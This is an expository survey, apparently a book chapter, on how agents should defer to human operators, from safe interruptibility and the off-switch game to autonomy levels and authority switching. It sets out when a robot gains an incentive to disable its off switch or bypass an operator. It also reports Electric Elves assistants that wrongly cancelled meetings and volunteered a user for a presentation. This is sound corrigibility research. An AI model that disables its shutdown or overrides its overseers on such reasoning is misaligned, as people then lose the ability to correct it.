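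Under these conditions, Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Ordinary Sarsa is not, but becomes so if it updates with an action drawn from its own policy, as virtual Sarsa does. They also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether every algorithm, including those that search directly for a good policy, can be made safe so easily. Langlois and Everitt show that these policy-search methods do respond to overrides if they treat the environment as a black box and consider only the total reward.

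Ignoring overrides also has a drawback, because Langlois and Everitt point out that it prevents an agent from detecting that it is damaging itself. If a rough track gradually bends the delivery robot's steering, so that the robot carries out different actions from those it chooses, a Q-learner plans as though the steering were sound.

A more serious problem arises if the operator can see something the robot cannot. In the modified-action model, an override depends only on the policy and the state. Suppose instead that the operator has a better camera and stops the robot exactly when a car is coming, which happens in half of its attempts to cross. Every completed crossing earns 10, so Q-learning values crossing at 10. Without the operator, crossing would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15. Safe interruptibility is therefore desirable when the operator's stops are unrelated to the task, like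 a nightly shutdown for maintenance, but the robot needs to learn from stops that are warnings.

### The operator as a cost

Subtracting a cost is the simplest way to put a person into the objective:

$$R'(s, a) = R(s, a) - c \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the person is involved}]$$

The indicator is 1 when the robot asks for help or the operator takes over, and 0 otherwise. For the original robot at the kerb, p is 0.9. An operator who always judges correctly would let it cross nine times in ten and stop it otherwise, so asking is worth 9 − c, while crossing alone is worth 5. The robot therefore asks if c is below 4 and crosses alone if c is higher.

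A penalty for asking for help can represent the value of a person's time, and Mirsky and colleagues describe research that weighs the burden of an interruption against the value of the information it might bring. A penalty for a human takeover, as in RLIF, usually also represents disapproval. The same penalty can reflect either a busy operator or a dangerous action, so a robot that minimises it may learn to avoid involving people when it most needs their help.

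In 2015, Armstrong proposed that the objective could also compensate an agent for the reward it loses when it is interrupted. If the robot gets 10 whenever the operator stops it on the watched road, that road is worth 10 however often the operator intervenes, so the robot has no reason to avoid the road or to keep the stop button working. A reward of 11 would give it a reason to provoke stops. The designer therefore has to set the amount exactly right, and even then the agent is only indifferent to being stopped.

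### The operator as a limit

A constraint removes actions instead of pricing them. If C(s) is the set of actions allowed in state s, Langlois and Everitt write

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is in } C(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. Suppose the policy gives 60 per cent to crossing, 30 to the detour and 10 to stopping. If the operator forbids crossing, the robot takes the detour 75 per cent of the time and stops 25 per cent of the time.

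Unlike a penalty, a constraint holds however large the reward for breaking it. A robot with a penalty of 4 for ignoring its operator would still do so to make an urgent delivery worth 1,000, but a robot that cannot cross without approval has to wait. Mirsky and colleagues suggest extending this approach from drone planning to present-day assistants, so that users can limit an assistant's tools, resources or tasks without specifying every action.

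A constraint still affects what the agent learns to do in situations the constraint doesn't cover. Suppose the rule against unapproved crossings covers one street, where the detour is worth 4, but not the next, where crossing is worth 5. A reward-maximising robot will choose the street without the rule. A filter that inspects the policy also creates an incentive for the agent to find behaviour that the filter wrongly allows, as happened when the agent found a blind spot in the Blocker.

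Problems can also appear when the company lifts a constraint. A robot that has never completed a crossing in fog has not learned from experience what one is worth. If its initial estimate was too optimistic, it will keep proposing to cross, which becomes dangerous once the rule no longer blocks it.

### A goal that only the person knows

The remaining approach changes what the robot is trying to maximise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a person and a robot that share a reward:

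$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$$

Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action and θ describes the person's goal. Only the person knows θ, so the robot assigns a probability to each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. At each step, both players choose actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. The game also has the usual states, transition probabilities and discount factor.

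Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Its standard form assumes that the person is performing a task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons why this is a poor model of assistance. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward might try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the owner. Second, people who know that a robot is learning from them often do better to teach the task than to perform it efficiently.

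In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, a person working alone would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.02. A robot that took this to mean a strong preference would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead made one of each, for a reward of 1, and the robot took this to mean near indifference, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Their combined reward would be about 4 higher, even though the person's own items would be worth 0.02 less.

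The shared reward gives the person an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, so neither needs a separate bonus. According to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the person has a reason to behave informatively because this makes the robot more helpful. Earlier models of digital assistants also had hidden goals but, unlike this game, treated the person as part of the environment.

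Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a problem with one decision-maker and a partly hidden state. The robot can act optimally using only the current state and its beliefs about θ, so it doesn't need to remember the entire history. The reduced problem is much easier than the general case of two players with private information, but it can still be very hard.

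### Why a robot might keep its off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action with value U to the person, but does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. A person who knows U and acts rationally allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. The value of waiting is therefore

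$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better of two options, acting at once or switching off. Waiting is never worse than either, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

At the kerb, U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. As before, crossing at once is worth 5 and deferring to a perfect judge 9, and the difference of 4 is the expected harm that the judge prevents. (This robot is unsure about the road and not about what the operator wants, but the argument requires only that the operator knows more about U.)

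If the operator allowed a crossing with probability q regardless of the traffic, deferring would be worth 5q, which is never more than 5. A robot that treats the operator's decisions as random in this way therefore has no reason to defer. To gain from deferring, it has to treat a stop as evidence that crossing would have been a mistake.

Real judges make mistakes. Suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not the road is clear. Deferring is then worth

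$$0.9 \times 10\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.1 \times 40\,\varepsilon = 9 - 13\varepsilon$$

This exceeds 5 only while ε is below 4/13, or about 0.31. The limit is lower for a more confident robot. With p at 0.99, crossing is worth 9.5 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.3ε, so deferring is better only if ε is below about 0.04. If the robot is certain that the road is clear, any chance of a mistaken stop makes deferring worse than crossing.

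Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means a less reliable judge. With β at 10, the operator would stop 27 per cent of safe crossings but allow only 2 per cent of unsafe ones, and deferring would be worth about 6.5. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

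$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi_H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by how strongly the person's approval, π_H, responds to the action's value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections were random, where C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person is, on average, more likely to approve worse actions, the first term is negative and the robot should not defer.

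Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and conclude that showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. A designer also cannot guarantee deference by making the robot uncertain about everything. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and adding uncertainty beyond that reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

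### Wrong goals, poor judges and private knowledge

The off-switch result depends on the robot considering that it might be wrong. Suppose its list of possible goals covers only how quickly a customer wants a parcel, but the customer's real concern is that the robot frightens their dog. Crossing looks good under every goal on the list, so the robot will interpret a stop as a mistake. A designer can add more goals but will not think of all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of such misspecification to later work. A rule against disabling the switch would still apply when the list is wrong, which is a good reason to combine the approaches.

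In the basic game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, but a robot may have other ways to learn. If it could disable the switch, inspect the road more closely and then decide, it might prefer to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Human error creates a dilemma that better statistics can reduce but not eliminate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is very certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational, while a very uncertain robot defers so often that it is of little use. But the robot may be able to learn the goal from a fallible partner. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, show that an agent can learn a shared reward efficiently if its choice of policy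 significantly affects what happens next. For example, the delivery robot could vary its route and see how its partner adapts. The partner in their study responds to the robot's policy by maximising expected utility, so the result does not cover an operator who panics.

Private knowledge can obstruct deference in either direction. If the person knows the goal and the robot does not, the person might benefit from misleading it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the person's message to the robot and finds that the person has no incentive to lie. This is reassuring when the person and the robot share an objective, but it is less informative about a street where the company, the customer and the pedestrians want different things.

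A robot with private knowledge may have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. Suppose its sensors give p = 0.9, while the operator has only a blurred video feed and believes that p is 0.75. For the operator, crossing is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, so they will stop the robot every time. Deferring is then worth 0 to the robot, and crossing is worth 5. The robot could send the operator its sensor readings, and an operator who trusts them should agree to the crossing. But an operator who has to rely on the robot for p can no longer check it independently.

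### An assistant that infers what to build

Until recently, researchers had tested these games only on very small problems, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used the video game Minecraft to create a much larger problem. A person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

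With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because its actions early in training were usually wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the likely rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. The assistant trained with a simulated person controlled by a model that imitated human players.

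Laidlaw and colleagues then ran 1,000 test episodes with unfamiliar houses. The simulated person working alone completed 70.8 per cent of the house with 200 placements and removals. With the best PPO assistant, the pair completed 74.1 per cent, and the person needed 191 actions. With AssistanceZero, they completed 79.8 per cent, the person needed 158 actions, and the assistant contributed 27 per cent of the house. Switching off AssistanceZero's search during the test made no appreciable difference.

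In a separate study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people took. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation. It also learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the player removed one block, the assistant removed the others at that height. RLIF would have used such an override to train the agent to avoid similar overrides, whereas this assistant inferred what the player wanted.

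Laidlaw and colleagues show that assistance games can work at a useful scale, but their experiment does not test the off-switch argument. The assistant had no off switch to disable and could not ask questions in words. The true goal was also always a house plan, the kind of goal the assistant had learned to expect, so the problem of a missing goal could not arise.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) reports that AssistanceZero performs well in practice, but that nobody had designed a learning algorithm that provably plays assistance games optimally. Finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. The paper proposes learning rules for a subclass called communication games. Under these rules, one player's behaviour changes more steadily than the other's so that the second player can adapt to it.

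### From proposal to execution

Cooperative games assume a common goal, but an operator may judge a robot's proposal by different standards from the robot's. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) therefore divides each decision into three stages: the robot proposes an action, the person evaluates it, and the system carries out the result. The type of evaluation is an explicit function of the proposal, the level of autonomy and the person's attention.

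If the person accepts a proposed action, they carry it out themselves under *advice*, and the robot carries it out under *authorisation*. If they reject it, they choose another action. A recovery policy takes over if the interaction breaks down, perhaps because the person is not paying attention. The model also includes direct control by the person or the robot.

Shekhar and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of three bridges.

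| Bridge | Immediate reward | Possible later reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10, with probability 0.8 |
| 2 | −15 if the person crosses, −40 if the robot does | 150, with probability 0.99 |
| 3 | −15 if the person crosses, 20 if the robot does | 112, with probability 0.9 |

The person discounts the future heavily, with a factor of 0.2, while the robot's is 0.99. Alone, the person takes bridge 1, for a value of 16.6, and the robot takes bridge 3, for about 120. The best plan is for the robot to recommend bridge 2 and for the person to cross it, which is worth about 132 with the robot's discount factor. If the person accepts this advice with probability ρ and otherwise takes bridge 1, its value is

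$$V = 132\rho + 16.6(1-\rho)$$

Advice has a value of about 126 if ρ is 0.95 and 40 if ρ is 0.2. It beats full autonomy only if ρ is above about 0.90. The formula uses the robot's discount factor for accepted advice and the person's for rejected advice, which makes the comparison uneven. Using 0.99 for both raises the value of a rejection to 22.9 but lowers the threshold only to 0.89, so advice still beats full autonomy only when ρ is high.

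In a simulated grid with the same bridges, attention affected both the modelled person's judgement and how well they carried out an action. Just above bridge 2, their probability of accepting advice to cross rose from 0.47 at the lowest attention level to 0.86 at the highest. The planner's best advice was to go left at low and medium attention, and to cross at high attention. No people took part, so these results don't show how real operators respond to advice.

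Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary Markov decision process could represent the same behaviour, but their model lets a designer change the rule for accepting proposals once, without rewriting every transition that depends on it. Modified-action processes also distinguish between chosen and executed actions, but researchers use them mainly to study how learning algorithms respond to overrides. The model by Shekhar and colleagues describes how the person decides.

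In the bridge example, the person has their own goals, but the planner treats their response as a known probability. A rejection therefore doesn't change the planner's assessment that bridge 2 is best, but it can lead the planner to choose advice the person is likely to accept. This is useful if the person is merely short-sighted, but harmful if they know that bridge 2 is unsafe.

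## Deciding when the agent acts and when the person does

Asking the operator helps the delivery robot only if the answer might change what the robot does and that change is worth more than c, the value of the operator's time and attention. The rewards at the kerb are enough to work out exactly when asking helps.

### The price of asking

Let p again be the probability that the road is clear, and suppose the operator always answers correctly. If the answer is "clear", the robot crosses for 10. Otherwise it takes the detour for 4. (In the previous section, an operator's stop left the robot with 0. Here it can still take the detour.) Stopping is never better than the detour, which leaves three options:

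$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cross} &= 10p - 40(1-p) = 50p - 40 \\
\text{detour} &= 4 \\
\text{ask} &= 10p + 4(1-p) - c = 4 + 6p - c
\end{aligned}$$

Asking beats the detour if 6p is more than c, and beats crossing if 44(1 − p) is more than c. The robot should therefore ask when

$$\frac{c}{6} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{44}$$

Asking gains the robot 6 if it would otherwise take the detour and the road is clear, and 44 if it would otherwise cross and the road is occupied, because it gets 4 instead of −40. The robot must therefore be very confident that the road is clear before it crosses without asking, but a modest doubt is enough to make it take the detour without asking.

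| Cost of asking, c | The robot asks when p is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 and 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.67 and 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.83 and 0.89 |
| Above about 5.3 | Never |

If every value of p were equally common, raising c from 1 to 4 would reduce the share of roads at which the robot asks from 81 to 24 per cent. At the usual p of 0.9, the robot always asks if c is just below 4.4 and always crosses without asking if c is just above it. The sensors, road and operator are the same in both cases, so the change in the cost term c alone moves the decision from the person to the robot.

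If the penalty for asking is above about 5.3, the robot does not ask even when p, the probability that the road is clear, is 0.88. At that value, crossing and the detour are equally good and an answer is worth the most. When p is 0.89, the robot crosses without asking, with an 11 per cent chance that the road is occupied.

Operators also make mistakes. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth less by

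$$\varepsilon\,\big[6p + 44(1-p)\big]$$

With ε at 0.1, the robot should ask only if p is between about 0.45 and 0.98, even if asking carries no penalty. Below that range, the road is probably occupied and a mistaken "clear" would be too harmful to risk. As in the off-switch game, deferring helps only if the person's answer is good enough to improve on the robot's own choice.

### When nobody answers

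The calculation treats c as fixed and assumes that the person always answers. Users of the Electric Elves, software assistants that managed meetings for a research group, were often away from their desks. Scerri and colleagues first gave each assistant, called Friday, two decision trees, which are sequences of tests learned from examples. One predicted the action the user would choose, and the other predicted whether the user would want Friday to take that action without asking.

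When the second tree told Friday to ask, Friday waited for as long as the user took to answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. They then put the system into continuous use and recorded four failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
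- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The five-minute limit suited users at workstations far better than users on handheld devices. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld. Scerri and colleagues modelled answers as equally likely to arrive at any moment, however long Friday had already waited. On that assumption, 37 per cent of questions sent to a workstation would still be unanswered after five minutes, compared with 92 per cent of those sent to a handheld. The limit therefore returned most decisions to Friday when users were on handhelds, which was also when it had the least information about where they were.

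A *transfer-of-control strategy* is a sequence of steps planned in advance in case the user doesn't answer. An example is "ask the user, wait five minutes, then decide", which Scerri and colleagues write as H(5)A. The sequence can also include a change to the team's arrangements, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes, which has a drawback but gives the user more time to answer.

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues weigh the quality of each party's decision against the cost of delay. If the agent asks a person and takes control back at time T, the expected utility is

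$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,\big[Q_H - W(t)\big]\,dt + P_{\text{none}}(T)\,\big[Q_A - W(T)\big]$$

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and P_none(T) is the probability that no answer has come by T. Q_H and Q_A are the expected qualities of the person's decision and the agent's, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until t.

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot takes five minutes on average to answer. With p at 0.9, the operator's decision is worth 9.4 and the robot's own is worth 5, a difference of 4.4. Each minute of waiting therefore brings an expected gain of about 4.4/5 = 0.88. If each minute of delay always reduces the reward by 0.5, the robot should keep waiting however long it has already waited, because the expected gain exceeds the loss by the same amount every minute.

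If the penalty for waiting grows over time, the robot has a best time to stop waiting for an answer. Suppose the penalty for waiting another minute is 0.1 after one minute, 0.2 after two and so on, perhaps because the robot is blocking more and more people on the pavement. The robot should take control back after 8.8 minutes, when the penalty for another minute rises above 0.88. About 17 per cent of questions would still be unanswered by then.

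Scerri and colleagues prove the general version of this rule. A strategy should end with the agent in control if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and the agent's. They also show that postponing a decision is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes itself. In one model, postponement was most valuable when the chance of an answer was neither very high nor very low, because a user who answers promptly doesn't need the extra time and one who can't be reached won't use it. No fixed number of postponements is best in every situation.

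In their estimates for the Electric Elves, the choice sometimes made a large difference to utility. For a small meeting with an active participant who was in the office, deciding alone had a utility of 14.8, while asking and then taking control back had a utility of 41.9. Asking and waiting without limit had a utility of −277, because the model's penalty for waiting rose exponentially. For a large meeting with a passive participant who was away from the department, asking first and deciding alone both had a utility of 14.6.

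Friday's planner considered 2,800 states for each meeting. If a user's rules forbade every action in one of those states, the planner also avoided any earlier action that might lead to it.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and about half of most users' meetings were delayed. For most users, Friday made at least half of these delays on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated any of the four failures, although it sometimes asked a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The users included the people who built the system, and there was no comparison group, so the results are stronger evidence that the planner worked in this office than that it would work in others.

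In a further experiment, as the penalty for rescheduling rose from a low level, Friday asked the user in more situations, but as it rose further, Friday asked in fewer. A mistake did little harm when the penalty was low, and rescheduling was clearly wrong when it was very high. The user's judgement was most useful in between, so higher stakes do not always lead an agent to consult a person more often.

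### Learning a level of autonomy for each situation

Friday's designers had to estimate how well people would decide and how soon they would answer. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns how people respond and chooses a level of autonomy along with each action. The paper's main example has four levels.

| Level | What the person does | Feedback the system can receive |
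|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Carries out the action | None in this model |
| 1: verified autonomy | Approves or refuses the action beforehand | Approval or disapproval |
| 2: supervised autonomy | Watches, and can override | An override, or no response |
| 3: unsupervised autonomy | Nothing | None |

The system combines three models. The *domain model* describes the environment and the cost of each action. The *autonomy model* lists the levels of autonomy and specifies which ones the system may use for each action in each situation. The *human feedback model* contains the probability of each kind of feedback, the cost of the person's involvement and what tends to happen when the person takes control. The feedback probabilities and the effects of human control are initially unknown, and the system estimates them from experience.

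Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ when the system acts, and τ(s, a, s′) the probability when the person takes over. The combined rule is

$$\bar{T} = \begin{cases} \tau(s,a,s') & \text{at level 0} \\ \lambda_{\text{yes}}\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda_{\text{no}}\,[s'=s] & \text{at level 1} \\ \lambda_{\text{none}}\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda_{\text{over}}\,\tau(s,a,s') & \text{at level 2} \\ T(s,a,s') & \text{at level 3} \end{cases}$$

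Each λ is the probability of one kind of feedback: approval, disapproval, no response or an override. The bracket [s′ = s] is 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise. It is included because the robot stays where it is when the person refuses its action.

Suppose the delivery robot successfully crosses a road in 95 per cent of attempts on its own and 99 per cent when the operator controls it. At level 1, if the operator approves 80 per cent of requests, the robot gets across 76 per cent of the time and stays put 20 per cent of the time because the operator refused. At level 2, if a supervisor overrides 10 per cent of attempts, it gets across 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 99 = 95.4 per cent of the time.

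The planner minimises the total penalty for reaching the goal, which includes penalties for the action, the autonomy level and the person's effort. The highest permitted level does not always give the lowest total. Suppose that supervising a crossing adds 1, each override adds another 10 and approving a crossing in advance adds 1.5. If the supervisor overrides 10 per cent of crossings, supervision adds 2 on average, so asking for approval gives a lower total as long as refusals are rare.

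#### Permission to explore

The system cannot know how a person will respond at a level it has never used, so it has to experiment. Ordinary exploration would let a robot try an unsupervised crossing at random, so Basich and colleagues propose *gated exploration*. The system considers moving to a neighbouring level, and is more likely to do so if it expects that level to meet its objective better. If it does not yet have permission to use that level, it must ask a person first.

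The robot's starting permissions also matter. Strict permissions slow it down and may keep it from reaching the best level of autonomy, but loose ones expose people to its early mistakes. Basich and colleagues recommend stricter limits where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians.

They define the system's *competence* for an action as the level with the lowest expected cost, given full knowledge of how the person responds. They prove that the system eventually uses this level in every situation under these conditions:

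- The person nearly always answers the same question in the same way.
- The person's feedback follows fixed probabilities that depend only on the present situation.
- The system continues to meet every combination of situation and action, and its estimates of the feedback converge to the true probabilities.
- A sequence of neighbouring levels, all of which the person would permit, connects the starting level to the best one.

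The last condition lets the person block the robot's progress. If the operator will never permit an unsupervised crossing, the robot's competence under this definition is at most level 2, even if it can cross alone. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that competence here describes the person and system together, and that an operator who misunderstands the robot can keep its competence low.

The same definition can also overstate ability. Suppose a supervisor never looks at the screen but approves every request for more autonomy. The robot will see no overrides and conclude that unsupervised operation is better, unless its domain model already includes the dangers the supervisor is missing. At level 3, it receives no human feedback that could correct the mistake.

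Differences that the robot cannot perceive cause another problem. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them, and cannot tell which doors are which. A person who consistently permits it to open only push doors will seem to the robot to answer at random. The robot may then settle on a low level of autonomy for all doors, even though the person's advice was correct.

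#### A delivery robot on a simulated campus

Basich and colleagues tested the system on a simulated campus, where a delivery robot had to pass through doors and over pedestrian crossings. It could see each door's colour, but the meaning of the colours varied between buildings. Some crossings had poor visibility, which its model did not include. At these obstacles, the robot could initially use only levels 0 and 1. Elsewhere, it could act without supervision.

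When the robot repeated one task, its use of the four levels changed as follows.

| Share of actions at | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (no autonomy) | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Level 1 (verified) | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2 (supervised) | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3 (unsupervised) | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The share of actions the robot took without human involvement started at 41.7 per cent, fell to 12.5 per cent when it was using supervision for half its actions, and ended at 87.5 per cent. By episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals, the robot was choosing the best level of autonomy in almost all the situations it could still encounter on its route. The feedback came from help the robot needed anyway, so nobody had to give feedback only to train it. The results are averages over ten trials.

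Across the whole campus, the robot chose the best level in only about 90 per cent of situations, because it had stopped visiting many of them. When it had a new random task in each episode, the figure approached 100 per cent by episode 450, with about 375 signals. In a second simulation, a self-driving car learned to pass a blocked lane with fewer than 60 signals. At first it could ask before entering the oncoming lane, but once there it needed a supervisor who could take over, because stopping to wait for an answer would be unsafe.

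The share of unsupervised actions can rise without the robot getting better at difficult ones. For example, the robot sometimes learned to go around a car park to avoid crossings with poor visibility, which is a reasonable way to save the operator's time but doesn't improve its ability to cross. The feedback came from a simulation, and Basich and colleagues left trials with people to future work. A real supervisor might grow careless as the robot improved, which would violate the assumption that feedback probabilities are fixed.

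### When an override is worth attempting

An operator can also take control without the robot offering it. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, calculate when this should happen. In their model, either the operator or an automatic controller has control at each step, and both try to minimise the same total cost. If the controller does not offer to hand over, an operator who decides to take over actually does so only with probability q, the *override propensity*, which reflects the combined effect of influences such as trust, workload and attention.

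Let h be the operator's cost of switching, a the controller's cost, and Δ the expected future saving from having the operator in control. While the controller is in charge, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Expected cost compared with no change |
|---|---|
| Leave the controller in charge | 0 |
| Operator attempts an override | h − qΔ |
| Both agree to a handover | h + a − Δ |

An override is better than no change if Δ is above h/q, and better than an agreed handover if Δ is below a/(1 − q). Both can be true only if

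$$q \geq \frac{h}{h+a}$$

This is the *override threshold*. Banik and Hovakimyan derive a version that varies with the state of the system and reduces to this ratio when the two switching costs depend on the state in the same way. In their test, h was 0.3 and a was 0.2, giving a threshold of 0.6. An operator with a q of 0.7 should override if Δ is between 0.43 and 0.67. Above that range, an agreed handover is better because it is certain to succeed.

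For an operator below the threshold, the costs in the table favour a handover once Δ exceeds h + a, which is 0.5 here. Banik and Hovakimyan's printed rule uses a/(1 − q) instead. With q at 0.3, it would transfer control once Δ passed 0.29, sooner than their own costs justify.

The method was tested on a simulated drone descending to a target height. The simulated operator steered faster than the automatic controller, but at a higher cost. The operator's override propensity was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during most of the descent and 0.4 near the end.

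Over 1,000 runs, the average cost was 40.5 with the paper's method, 43.2 with the operator always in control and 45.6 with the controller always in control. The method reduced the cost by about 6 and 11 per cent respectively. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which its table of results does not support. A simpler rule, which called in the operator whenever the drone was far from its target, had a cost of 55.3, higher than with either one always in control.

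This comparison shows that the benefits of switching have to outweigh its drawbacks. It does not show that the threshold predicts what people do, because the method was given the operator's override propensity in advance, and Banik and Hovakimyan did not calibrate it to real operators.

### Learning when to switch

To use the threshold with a real operator, Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating q from experience. Among the occasions when the automatic controller was in charge and did not offer to hand over, the system calculates the share in which the operator overrode it. To adapt faster, the system can give recent occasions more weight.

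This estimate has the same weakness as the intervention rate, because an operator who does not intervene may have nothing to correct. Suppose the controller makes a serious mistake in two runs out of 100, and the operator catches both. The estimate of q is 0.02, far below the threshold of 0.6, so a system following the rule would not rely on this operator, who missed no serious mistakes. A better estimate would count only the occasions when an override was needed, but someone would have to identify them.

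A more general form of learned switching treats the choice of controller as an action in its own right. A reinforcement learning algorithm can estimate the value of giving control to the robot or to the person in each state. A simple version learns from

$$Q(s,d) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r - c_d + \gamma \max_{d'}\big(Q(s',d') - k\,[d' \neq d]\big)\Big]$$

where d is the party in control, c_d is the cost of using that party and k is the cost of changing over.

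For example, suppose that in fog the robot crosses safely 80 per cent of the time and the operator 95 per cent. With the usual rewards, their expected rewards are 0 and 7.5. If using the operator's time reduces the reward by 3 and the changeover reduces it by 1, handing over still yields 3.5, so the system should do so. On a clear day, when both cross safely 99 per cent of the time, the robot should keep control. A switch based only on the two parties' overall success rates would make the same choice in both conditions.

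But a learned switch affects the data it learns from. If the system always gives foggy crossings to the operator, it will have no data showing that a new sensor has made the robot better at them. Some trials in fog could reveal the improvement, but they would also put the robot on the road when it may be least safe. Basich and colleagues' rule that a person must approve each new level of autonomy is a sensible precaution here.

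Friday's decision trees were an early form of learned switching. They used users' answers to learn when to ask, but did not account for the harm of a wrong cancellation or of keeping colleagues waiting. AGSA's gating agent also learned from people's judgements of its decisions. Both systems depend on people being able to judge when a transfer of control was worthwhile, which may be harder than judging whether the parcel arrived safely.

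### Combining commands

Taking turns is awkward when the person and the machine are both useful at the same moment. Someone guiding a robotic arm may know which cup they want but have trouble aligning the hand with its handle. Blending takes a weighted average of their commands, with α again as the machine's weight. If the person commands a forward speed of 10 centimetres per second, the machine commands 5, and α is 0.6, the hand moves at 7.

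To help, the machine has to know where the person is trying to go. One approach is to assign a probability to each possible goal g and update it after every command:

$$P(g \mid u_1,\dots,u_n) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(u_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Here u_i is the person's command in state s_i. Suppose a person is equally likely at first to want either of two cups, then makes three movements that are each twice as likely if they want the left one. The odds are then 8 to 1 for the left cup, or a probability of 89 per cent. The system can raise α as this probability rises, so the machine gains control as the person's goal becomes clearer.

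The prediction can still be wrong when the percentage is high. If the person wants to push the left cup aside to reach a spoon, and the spoon is not on the list of goals, the machine may give the cup a high percentage and steer the hand towards its handle. The person then has to work against the assistance, and more assistance makes the task harder.

In *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023) contrast blending with what they call policy shaping. (Griffith and colleagues' paper *Policy Shaping* introduced a different method, Advise.) In blending, the person's and the agent's commands reach the robot in parallel, even though they may differ in nature and meaning. In policy shaping, the person's command goes to the autonomous agent, which takes it into account and then issues the only command the robot receives. According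 to Yousefi and colleagues, earlier studies found that policy shaping performed better in some situations but that users felt less comfortable with it.

### The closest acceptable action

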